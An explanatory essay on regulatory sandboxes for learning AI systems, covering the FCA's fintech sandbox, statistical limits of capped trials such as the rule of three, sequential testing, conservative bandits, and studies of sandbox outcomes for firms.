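# Regulatory sandboxes for AI systems that learn from real deployment

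## What is a regulatory sandbox, and why would a learning AI system need one?

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited, supervised trial in which selected firms try a product on real people, often while the regulator waives or declines to enforce specific rules. The idea comes from finance. In 2014 Britain's finance minister asked the government's chief scientific adviser for a report on financial technology, and the report recommended a "regulatory sandbox". In the March 2015 Budget, the government asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, to develop one (UK government, *Science advice driving innovation*, 2025). The FCA published its proposal that November and opened the scheme to applicants in mid-2016.

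*Regulatory sandbox* (2015), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), proposed a "safe space" in which businesses could test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". The FCA meant to postpone only some of those consequences. Regulators had run similar trials before, as when the central bank of the Philippines let two telecommunications firms pilot mobile money in 2004, years before it issued rules on the subject. But other countries copied the British version. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), a sceptical review of the first decade by an American law professor, notes that more than fifty countries followed with fintech sandboxes, and that the model then spread to other fields, including driverless cars and the practice of law. *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), by the Datasphere Initiative, which tracks these schemes, counts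 263 sandboxes, 90 of them for AI, in 93 countries. The number will probably grow, since the European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or join one, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

According to Allen, this activity has two goals, to lower regulatory barriers for new firms and to let regulators learn about a technology by watching it in use. The second goal is more interesting for AI systems that change through use.

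### The regulator's tools

A firm with a new financial product can face two obstacles, and Ferguson (2016), presenting the sandbox scheme for the FCA, matched a tool to each. Providing financial services without authorisation is a criminal offence in Britain, so an unauthorised start-up cannot lawfully try its idea even on a handful of customers. A firm that is already authorised does not know how the regulator will react to the product and fears being punished afterwards.

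For start-ups, the FCA devised restricted authorisation, a licence that permits only the test. The firm must meet requirements in proportion to what it is testing. Once it can meet the full requirements, it applies to have the restrictions lifted and does not need a new authorisation. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) records that staff used this tool more than any other in the first year, and that the restrictions limited each firm to the volumes in its testing plan.

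The remaining tools deal with uncertainty about the rules. With individual guidance, the FCA tells a firm how it interprets a rule as applied to the test, and a firm that follows the guidance can count on the FCA not to act against it. In a no-enforcement letter, the FCA promises to take no action over the test as long as the firm keeps to the agreed conditions. The FCA can still close the trial, and the firm stays liable to its customers. A waiver suspends or modifies a specific rule for the length of the trial. British law allows this only where the rule would be unduly burdensome or would fail to achieve its purpose, and where waiving it would not damage the FCA's objectives. In 2015 the FCA could not waive requirements that came from EU law.

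Of these four, only the waiver permits conduct that would otherwise break a rule. The scheme that made sandboxes popular relied mainly on a small licence with a volume limit. Many definitions make this distinction easy to miss because they focus on relaxing rules. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a guide for governments, describes a sandbox as typically involving "a temporary regulatory waiver or flexibility".

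### What a sandbox is not

The FCA already had an advice office, the Innovation Hub, which had helped more than 175 businesses in its first year. An advice office answers questions but does not put a product in front of customers. A laboratory testbed runs the product, but on recorded or invented data. The FCA suggested that industry build one and called it a "virtual sandbox". Firms would try their software on public or shared data sets without entering the market, so no consumer could lose money. An ordinary pilot involves real customers, but the firm runs it on its own authority, under all the usual rules, without agreeing limits or safeguards with a regulator beforehand.

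The word "sandbox" is more ambiguous in AI, partly because programmers have long used it for a sealed-off environment where code can do no damage outside, which is nearly the opposite of a trial on the public. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a technical sandbox, which supplies tools for measuring things like accuracy and bias, from a regulatory one, in which a public authority supervises and interprets the law. Some well-known schemes are mostly technical. In Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, for example, developers, deployers and outside testers work through a shared catalogue of tests, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*. The Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* (2026), which announced the headline count of 90 AI sandboxes, classes only 46 of them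 as regulatory, with 15 operational, 13 hybrid and 16 given no type.

### How an AI system learns from use

One example the FCA gave in 2015 was a trial of robo-advice, which is financial advice generated by an algorithm. A limited number of consumers would use the service, and human advisers would review each piece of advice before any transaction. The firm would learn how people interact with the platform and how the algorithm compares with human judgement.

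The firm learns from that trial, but the algorithm may stay the same. A learning system, by contrast, is one whose behaviour changes after release because of data from its use. In a frozen system, the parts that determine its behaviour stay the same between approved versions.

The most literal kind of learning changes a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its output. Some systems update their weights continuously. The junk filter in a desktop mail program, for example, can adjust its scores for particular words each time the owner marks a message as junk. More commonly, the maker stores records of use and retrains the model at intervals. A bank might rebuild its card-fraud model every quarter on the payments that customers later disputed, and some chatbot makers train new models on their users' conversations.

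A system's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Developers can retune a system in response to how it performs or how people use it. The maker of a doorbell camera might raise the confidence threshold for announcing a visitor after complaints about false alarms, and a chatbot's developer might rewrite its standing instructions after seeing how customers use it. Stored memory can change behaviour too. A digital assistant that keeps notes on its user and draws on them in later conversations can stop suggesting chicken recipes to someone who once mentioned being vegetarian.

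Quarterly retraining gives a supervisor a series of dated versions that can each be tested before going live, whereas continuous updating leaves no version in place long enough to test properly. An inspector who compared only the weights would also miss a retuned threshold or a change in stored memory, which in effect gives each user a different version of the system.

### Why ordinary approval fits badly

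Laboratory tests often do not settle how an AI system will behave, which is why it may need to be tested with the public. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that models can pass their developers' internal tests and then perform worse in the real world, and that training data may not match the conditions in which a system is later used. It is also hard to predict how people will respond to a system. They may misread its advice, trust it too much, or find ways around it, and no data set contains their reactions to a product that nobody has used yet.

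Even a live trial can distort this evidence. The FCA considered testing only on customers who had given informed consent, as clinical trials do. It saw a risk that some customers would not understand what they were agreeing to. It also saw that people who know they are in a test may behave differently, and that cautious people may decline to join. Because of these last two problems, the most obvious way to protect participants can also make the results less representative of other customers.

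Real use can also harm people. In several early trials, firms used digital currencies to send money abroad, and the FCA often required them to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. That works for payments because a refund replaces the lost money, but it would do little for a patient who had received the wrong dose.

Regulators usually require a product to be tested before it is sold, which works as long as the product doesn't change after the test. When a regulator approves a medical device, for example, its evidence applies to a particular version. If the device's software then retrains on data from the patients of the hospital that bought it, that evidence applies only to an earlier version. The regulator could demand a new application for every change, but this would be slow for a system that changes quarterly and unworkable for one that changes hourly. It could require the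 system to stay frozen, but this would give up any improvement that real use might have brought. Or it could try to approve changes before they happen, which requires some idea of what they will be.

A sandbox limits exposure, meaning the number of people, transactions, decisions or miles in the trial, so the regulator does not need to hold the product constant. A cap of 500 customers still limits how many people can be harmed if the system's behaviour changes, at least where any harm stays with the people who take part. This is the main reason to think that sandboxes might suit learning systems.

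### Drift and feedback loops

Freezing a system would not keep its performance constant. Performance can change over time, which is called drift, because of changes in the inputs, the users or the system itself. A frozen fraud model stops less fraud when criminals invent a new scam, or when bank staff grow tired of its warnings and begin to click past them. Retraining can fix the first problem, but it can also introduce new errors. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the frozen system is safer. It has to compare how the performance of both systems may change, given that only the learning system might adapt.

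Feedback loops are harder to spot. They arise when a system's outputs shape the data later used to train it. Suppose a lender grants loans only to applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 90 per cent. The true rate among recent immigrants is 95 per cent, but the model has seen few of them and predicts 85 per cent. The lender turns them all down, so next year's training data contain no repayment records for the group that could correct the prediction.

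If the error runs the other way, and the model predicts a repayment rate of 95 per cent when the true rate is 85, the lender approves these applicants, about 15 in every 100 default, and retraining lowers the prediction towards the true rate. The lender's data therefore correct only the predictions that were too generous. More data of the same kind will not correct those that were too harsh, and because the lender can only check predictions for loans it actually made, the model may appear to improve every year.

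Feedback loops can also make a system less accurate because its warnings worked. For example, a hospital system might warn nurses that a patient is likely to deteriorate. If the nurses act on the warning and the patient recovers, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. If the maker retrains the system on such records without accounting for the treatment, the system will give lower risk scores to the patients its warnings helped.

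A known remedy in the lending case is to lend to a small random sample of the people the model would refuse and see whether they repay. This costs money, and it is an experiment on people's finances. A supervised trial seems a sensible way to do it, because the regulator and the firm can agree in advance on the sample size and who bears the losses. But the FCA ran its trials in six-month periods, long enough for perhaps two quarterly retrainings, while a loan may take years to go bad.

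Not every learning system needs a sandbox. Spam filters and doorbell cameras change all the time without anyone's permission, and a waiver is useless where no rule stands in the way. The FCA required applicants to show a genuine need for the trial, and the OECD advises regulators to check whether a sandbox is the right instrument before designing one. Allen goes further and argues that the fintech record gives only limited support for AI sandboxes and that generative AI may not merit looser legal protections. The case for a sandbox is strongest where an existing rule blocks a useful trial, or where the regulator would otherwise see no data from real use.

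### Four questions for any trial

Whoever designs such a trial must first decide who can enter. The FCA's entry criteria asked whether the product fell within financial services, whether it was genuinely new, whether consumers stood to benefit, whether it needed a sandbox, and whether the firm had prepared adequately. Such criteria keep out frivolous and unprepared applicants, but they also make the participants unlike the firms outside, which, as Allen observes, limits what a regulator can learn from them about the rest of the market.

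The simplest way to cap the harm from a trial is to limit its volume. The FCA also considered requiring informed consent, giving customers the ordinary rights to complain and be compensated, and requiring firms to cover every loss, including investment losses, and prove they had the capital to do so. It preferred to choose the safeguards case by case. For a trial of payments on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, it suggested admitting only sophisticated customers and checking every day that transactions had gone through correctly.

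The FCA required every firm to have an exit plan, so that the test could stop at any point with as little damage to customers as possible. It also required a final report, after which the firm decided whether to launch. The end of a trial causes trouble even for products that don't change, and the Datasphere Initiative lists what happens after a sandbox among the persistent questions that businesses raise. A learning system adds a complication because it changes during the trial. Somebody has to say which version the results cover, and whether it may keep learning once the cap is lifted.

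The last question is who oversees the regulator. In the FCA's scheme, a case officer helped the firm design its test and supported it throughout, and the FCA then reviewed the outcome. The FCA also wrote the first published assessment of the whole scheme. Allen considers such conditions highly conducive to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to put the firms it supervises ahead of the public. This can happen even when the staff are honest, because those who have spent six months helping a product succeed are also among the people best placed to say that it should not go on sale.

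## How much can a capped trial show about safety?

Capping a trial limits both the harm it can do and the evidence it can produce. The expected harm is the exposure multiplied by the harm rate and the average severity of each harm. For example, an AI telephone service might tell callers whether an injury needs hospital treatment. If once in every 1,000 calls it tells somebody with a serious injury to stay at home, and each of these mistakes does £40,000 of damage on average, a trial capped at 250 calls has an expected harm of 250 × 0.001 × £40,000, or £10,000.

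But the regulator doesn't know the harm rate, and the trial is largely meant to measure it. Each call has a 0.999 chance of avoiding a serious mistake, so the chance that all 250 calls avoid one is 0.999^250, or about 0.78. Most trials of this size would therefore have no serious mistakes, even though the same system would seriously harm about 1,000 people if a million called it.

### The rule of three

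A perfect record does rule out some harm rates. Suppose the true rate is p and the uses are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of n uses without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% level, the highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their operations. The paper gives the rule for n above 30.

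After 250 clean calls, the upper bound is 3/250, or 1.2%, which is twelve times the example's true rate of one in 1,000. The table shows what longer trials would add at that true rate.

| Calls | Chance of seeing no serious harm | Upper bound after a clean record | Expected serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.78 | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.3% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 3 |

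If the telephone service makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 calls, the regulator needs about 3,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Over that many calls it should expect three, at a cost of £120,000. The expected number is still three when the regulator tests for a lower rate, because the test has to be longer. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million uses, and a system with that rate would cause three harms on average during the test. A safer system would cause less harm in a test of the same length. If the telephone service made a serious mistake only once in 10,000 calls, 3,000 calls would cause 0.3 serious harms on average.

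Small trials can still catch systems that are much worse than expected. A system that harmed one caller in 20 would almost never get through 250 calls without harming anyone. The regulator can then raise the cap in steps. If the first 250 calls cause no serious harm, the rate of serious harm is probably below 1.2%, so another 250 should cause at most three serious harms on average. If those calls cause none either, the bound falls to 0.6%, and the next 500 should also cause at most three on average. Four doublings would take the trial from 250 calls to 4,000. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals also uses patient numbers as thresholds.

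Drug regulators already use the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect never appeared in a drug's trials, their guidance recommends the rule over a frequency calculated from voluntary reports. The article also warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit on its frequency, not an estimate.

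The rule is also less useful when some harm would occur even without the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller that was planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the investigators expected about 16 cases in a group that size, so they added a comparison group. The telephone service would also need one, since some callers will come to harm whatever advice they get.

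### Why rare harms need so many miles

Road deaths are rare per mile, so applying the rule of three to them requires a great deal of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher than human drivers'. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448, an international standard for road-vehicle safety, uses the same formula to set its test distance.

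That distance is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that they were 20% safer than people, with a false-positive rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. More common harms require much less driving. A clean record of 3.9 million miles would be enough for reported injuries, and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

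Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has driven about the minimum distance. It reports about 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, puts the national death rate at 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024. That rate lowers the minimum to 250 million miles. But the formula applies only if none of those miles involved a death and the system stayed the same throughout. Waymo kept changing its software over the several years it took to drive them.

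The evidence is now strong for less extreme outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). A trial capped at a few thousand miles could not have produced either result.

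### What an update does to the evidence

Suppose the telephone service retrains after every 500 calls. Each version handles at most 500 calls before the next one replaces it, so even a perfect record can't bring the bound for any one version below about 0.6%. After twenty clean versions, the regulator has seen 10,000 clean calls, which supports a bound of 0.03% on the average rate across those versions. One of them could still have had a rate of 0.6% if the others had a rate of zero. The pooled figure gives no bound for the twenty-first version, which nobody has used yet.

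Kalra and Paddock saw the same problem for cars, where confirming a change in performance would take many millions of miles of driving. Forbidding updates until the evidence is in would also delay any improvements they would bring. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) asked how to trade small short-term risks against larger gains later.

A regulator can keep some of the evidence from an old version by limiting how much an update changes the system's answers. Suppose the new version gives a different answer from the old one in at most one call in 2,000. Its harm rate can't exceed the old rate by more than 0.05 percentage points, even if every changed answer is harmful. If the old version had 3,000 calls without harm and an upper bound of 0.1% on its harm rate, the new version starts with a bound of 0.15%. The firm can estimate the share of changed answers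 by running both versions on recorded calls, which puts nobody at risk. This works only if the recorded calls resemble future ones, and if the harm depends on the answer alone.

The allowances also add up. After twenty updates of this size, the bound would be 1.1%. A similar gradual decline can follow when medical regulators approve one small change after another. Some of the increase is an artefact of the method, because combining several cautious bounds gives a more pessimistic result than the 95% label suggests, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out.

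A regulator could also give the old evidence partial weight. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when no harmful event has occurred, it is better to use all the available information openly than to rely on deliberately cautious defaults. For example, the regulator might count each call to the old version as a tenth of a call to the new one. Then 3,000 old calls and 500 new ones, all without harm, would count as 800, and the bound would be about 0.4%. But the fraction is a matter of judgement, and the firm has an interest in a larger one.

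### Stopping rules and repeated looks

A stopping rule halts or pauses a trial when a result specified in advance occurs. The simplest rule stops the trial at the first serious harm. The rule of three still applies, because a trial with no serious harm after 3,000 calls also had none at every earlier check. But the stopping rule will also halt some trials of good systems. A system that causes serious harm once in 10,000 calls has a 26% chance of doing so at least once within 3,000. If the regulator considers one in 10,000 acceptable, about a quarter of such trials would stop unnecessarily.

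When harms are common enough to count, the regulator can compare the AI system with a control group. The usual test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups were the same. If there is no real difference, treating a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of one produces a false alarm 5% of the time. This rate holds for a single test at a sample size fixed beforehand. If the regulator checks every day and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and the overall rate rises above 5%.

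Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which both groups had the same 30% chance of success. When each group had 143 participants, one had 45 successes and the other 29, and the p-value was 0.042. By the planned end of the trial, the groups were much larger but the gap was still 16 successes, and the p-value was 0.212. Anyone who stopped at the earlier point would have reported an effect that did not exist. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, found that continuous checking can more than double the false-alarm rate by 10,000 observations, and that someone who never stops checking is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

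A firm can also exploit this. If it may end the trial whenever the results look good, it will tend to stop when chance has favoured it. It may also ask for more time after a bad result, which is why *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* rules out extending a driving test under the standard method. Retraining can have the same effect. Suppose the telephone service makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 calls on average and must complete 3,000 calls without one to pass. Its chance of passing is about 5%. If the firm retrains the system and restarts the test after each failure, and the retraining achieves nothing, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 40%.

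One remedy is to divide the 5% error allowance among several planned looks at the data. Ciolino and colleagues explain that, with five looks, the Pocock method requires a p-value below about 0.016 each time, while the O'Brien–Fleming method is very strict early on and ends at about 0.04. Error-spending functions make the timing more flexible by setting how much of the allowance may be used by the time the trial has collected a given share of its data. Under the formulas in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, the Pocock-like function allows about 3.1 of the 5 percentage points to be used by the halfway point, and the O'Brien–Fleming-like function allows about 0.6. Early strictness makes sense for claims that a treatment works, since small samples are unstable. For harm, it seems better to use more of the allowance early, so that the regulator can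 act before many people have used the product.

Investigators used this method in a Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove clots from stroke patients. They planned for 690 patients and set a p-value threshold of 0.0125 for the first look at the results. When 174 patients had completed follow-up, the p-value was 0.004, and they stopped enrolling. Ciolino and colleagues recommend that an independent board review such results and treat the thresholds as guidance. That lets the board consider other evidence, but in a sandbox the same discretion would also allow a regulator who had grown close to the firm to let a bad trial continue.

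Planned looks at the data suit clinical trials better than software, which produces data continuously. A confidence sequence removes the need to plan them. It is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. An experimenter can therefore decide when to stop based on the data so far and still trust the current interval, as *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) explains.

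Johari and colleagues built an equivalent test for companies that compare two versions of a web page. It calculates how many times better the data fit a range of possible differences than no difference, and declares a difference when this ratio reaches 20. If there is no difference, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with £1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long the game lasts. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) checked a method of this type on simulated surveys with no real effect, testing after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while the always-valid method kept the rate below 5%. However, the always-valid method gives wider intervals at any given sample size.

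Netflix continuously monitors its canary tests, which run a new version of its software on a small scale before the full release. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how the test stops automatically when performance gets worse. A supervised trial of a learning system would need something similar, although bad medical advice is much harder to detect and correct than a slow video.

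### Conservative bandits and safe exploration

A fixed cap doesn't change with the trial's results, but a conservative bandit algorithm allows more experiments as good results accumulate. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. To find the best option, it has to try unfamiliar ones, some of which will be bad.

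*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) added the condition that, at every point, the total expected reward so far must be at least a set share of what a familiar default option would have earned. The paper's example is a company that wants to improve its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue.

The algorithm keeps a budget, which is the amount by which the total reward so far exceeds the required minimum. Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and the required share is 90%, or 0.45. Each round of the default adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried option might earn nothing, so the algorithm needs a budget of 0.45, or nine rounds of the default, before it can try one. Once it has some results for an option, it replaces the zero with a cautious estimate of that option's reward. In each round it picks the option that could plausibly be best,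 checks whether the budget would stay at or above zero after a bad outcome, and uses the default if not.

This protection reduces the reward earned during learning. Wu and colleagues proved that the reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the permitted loss, so halving the permitted loss from 10% to 5% about doubles the reduction. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In their simulations, the constrained algorithm eventually performed nearly as well as an unconstrained one.

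For the telephone service, the default could be a nurse, and the AI system would take more calls as its record improved. But the condition applies to the total reward, so faster advice for 1,000 callers could make up for a disaster for one. It also applies to expected rewards, and bad luck can push the actual rewards lower. Later versions are stricter. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains the rewards actually received. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every choice to reach the set share of the default's reward, so the algorithm can't use earlier good results to offset a risky choice. Even then, a choice that is good on average can turn out badly for one caller.

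The problem is harder when an action changes the situation that follows. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that returning to the default may not rebuild the budget immediately. For example, a doctor who puts a patient back on the standard drug after a bad experiment is treating a sicker patient than before.

Some recent methods are designed to avoid irreparable mistakes. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the algorithm can switch to a fallback known to be safe when the right action is uncertain. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) describes a method closer to periodic retraining. It starts with tight safety limits and loosens them over successive releases, which lets a recommender system try items it has never shown before.

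In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm they tested on real robots. It draws a set of plausible models of how the robot and its surroundings behave, and chooses only actions that stay within the safety limits in all of them. They proved that under certain conditions the robot stays safe throughout learning with high probability. All three methods depend on somebody supplying the safe fallback or the limits. An engineer can write down a maximum force for a robot arm, but it is much less clear how to write down the limit for an adviser who must not mislead people.

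### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three applies only when every use is independent of the others. But the 3,000 calls might come from 100 people who each rang 30 times. If the mistakes depend mainly on who is calling, perhaps because the system misunderstands certain accents, the trial has closer to 100 independent observations, and the bound is nearer 3% than 0.1%.

Failures can also affect every caller at once. Suppose each release has a one in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes the system give every caller dangerous advice. The expected harm per call is the same as before, but 999 in 1,000 releases would complete a trial of any length without a failure.

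Conditions may also be easier during the trial than in later use. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, cite a study of driverless cars in San Francisco in which the early test areas had a lower ordinary crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the cars drove where the ordinary rate was more than 30% above the county's. A bound calculated from the early miles would have been too optimistic for the later ones.

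The trial must also be able to detect harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports no harmful events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked and how long they followed the patients. If the telephone service's monitoring detects only half of the serious mistakes, the bound after a clean record doubles to 6/n. A firm that relied on complaints might miss most of these mistakes, since a caller wrongly advised to stay at home may never connect the outcome with the advice.

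These problems are worse when mistakes take a long time to discover. Suppose the service takes 20 calls a day and a serious mistake comes to light only after 90 days. By then the service has taken another 1,800 calls, and a system that retrains every 500 calls has changed at least three times, so the evidence concerns a version no longer in use. A stopping rule can't respond to the mistake during those 90 days because nobody knows about it. A cap of 250 calls would have ended the trial on the thirteenth day, whether or not anyone had noticed a mistake. However, a cap protects people only from harms that grow with use, and some harms from frontier AI do not.

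## What did financial sandboxes achieve?

Most of the harm a financial trial can do grows with use, because each extra customer is another person who can lose money. Caps on use should therefore suit financial products fairly well. The FCA has run its sandbox for ten years, long enough for economists to compare the firms that entered with similar firms that did not.

### How the FCA ran its trials

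In the early years, the FCA admitted firms in cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year. It judged applicants on scope, novelty, consumer benefit, need for a sandbox and readiness to test. According to the FCA's 2017 review, 146 firms applied to the first two cohorts. The FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those went on to test. Some firms couldn't run their tests as planned because banks would not give them accounts, an obstacle that a licence or waiver doesn't remove.

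Every firm had to meet a standard set of safeguards, and the FCA added others to fit the product. For example, one firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or else lend the customer 95% of its market value, interest-free. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital in case the houses did not sell.

In most trials of robo-advice, qualified advisers checked the algorithm's advice. One firm had an experienced adviser sit in while the customer received the automated advice. The adviser could correct a recommendation before the customer heard it, and the firm could then amend the algorithm. Another firm wanted to test the whole process without a human stepping in partway through. It automatically sent each customer a report, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that an adviser had approved it.

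The trial with the adviser in the room came close to testing a learning system, since corrections from real use could change the algorithm. It also partly avoided the trade-off between harm and evidence. If an adviser catches a bad recommendation, the firm learns about the error without the customer being harmed. A trial can then continue long enough to reveal fairly rare errors with little harm to customers, provided the advisers notice them. But paying an adviser to check everything removes much of the benefit of automation, and someone eventually has to decide when the checking can stop.

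The FCA reported encouraging results for its first cohort. Three quarters of the firms completed testing, and about 90% of those were heading for a wider launch. At least 40% of the firms that completed testing received investment during or after the test. About a third of the firms that tested changed their business model significantly as a result. However, these figures have no comparison group, and the FCA had picked the firms partly for their promise, so many might have done well without the sandbox.

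### Did the firms benefit?

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, tried to separate the effect of the sandbox from the effect of being a promising firm. They collected data on the capital that British fintech firms raised from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA accepted 118 firms into its sandbox in five cohorts during that period.

The main method compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that the FCA also judged good enough to admit, but only later. For the first cohort, which entered in November 2016, the comparison group was the firms that entered in 2018 and 2019. Over the two years after entry, firms raised about 15% more, or roughly $700,000 each, than those that had not yet entered. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and a firm's entry date was unrelated to its observable characteristics.

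Comparing entrants with firms that never entered, matched by age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender, gave almost the same result, 15.1%. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also found that entry increased the probability of raising capital by 50% and increased survival and patenting.

Part of the gain seems to come from the FCA's help with regulation, since firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law benefited less. The rest seems to come from reassuring investors, and Cornelli and colleagues argue that admission to the sandbox acts as a certificate of quality. The gain was larger for small and young firms, which investors find hard to judge, and firms that entered attracted more first-time and foreign investors.

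The timing supports this, but it is also a little worrying. The effect on funding was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, and a test lasted six months, so investors were responding largely to the FCA's decision to admit the firm, before anyone had the final results.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the same five cohorts in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* and found no measurable gain after entry. They matched each sandbox start-up with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year, then examined whether the sandbox firms differed from the others and whether they improved after entry.

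The sandbox firms had 22 employees on average, compared with 11 in the matched firms, and they raised capital in 17% of quarters, compared with 13%. But neither their size nor their fundraising increased significantly after they entered the sandbox. On this evidence, the sandbox mostly attracted or selected firms that were already stronger.

The samples were small, with 46 sandbox firms in the analysis of company accounts and 38 in the analysis of fundraising. Small samples can easily miss a real effect, but I doubt this explains the whole disagreement.

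Sandbox firms had raised capital in 19.6% of quarters before they entered, so a 50% increase would have added almost 10 percentage points. Hellmann and colleagues estimate a fall of 1.4 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so a gain that large is unlikely. They suggest that the results may differ partly because Cornelli and colleagues' statistical model allowed the effect of entry to vary with a firm's characteristics.

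Hellmann and colleagues also studied firms that never entered the sandbox. After a start-up joined, more new high-growth firms appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more firms outside the sandbox raised capital after four quarters. One possible reason is that other firms learn what the regulator will accept. For example, an equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect similar treatment.

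This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the economists tested each outcome in nine quarters, from four before entry to four after, and only a few of the results were statistically significant. Some of those could be due to chance. But if the benefit to outsiders is real, the sandbox also helped rivals, so comparing the two groups would understate what it did for the firms inside.

### What happened to the customers?

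Neither team measured whether customers were better or worse off. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. Capital, survival and patents are poor measures of customers' welfare, because a lender can attract investors and survive for years by overcharging its borrowers.

The FCA's 2017 review reports that every test kept to the standard safeguards, which shows that firms followed the agreed procedure. It gives no count of complaints, losses or refunds across the trials, so readers can't calculate a harm rate or compare it with the rate for similar products outside the sandbox.

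Some individual tests did measure benefits to customers. In one, a bank and a technology firm offered an app that found money customers could afford to save, and its users saved significantly more than a control group of similar customers. A firm that used digital currency to send money to South Africa found its transfers were 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. The FCA could have asked firms to include a comparable measure of harm in each final report. For a learning system, firms would also need to record the date of the measurement and the system's version number.

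### Automatic entry in Australia

Australia, by contrast, has since 2020 let firms test certain financial services without a licence for up to 24 months if they notify the regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). A firm must explain why its service is new and why the public benefit outweighs any harm. According to ASIC's *INFO 248 Enhanced regulatory sandbox*, ASIC normally relies on what the firm has written and does not ask for more. If ASIC does not reply within 30 days, the exemption starts on the 31st day.

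Fixed limits replace safeguards designed for each firm. A retail customer can commit at most A$10,000 to certain products, and the total for all customers can't exceed A$5 million. The total includes related companies and any earlier use of the exemption, so a firm can't reset it by starting again. The law firm McCullough Robertson (2020) notes that the rules don't limit the number of customers. A firm could therefore serve 500 customers who each commit A$10,000, or 50,000 who each commit A$100.

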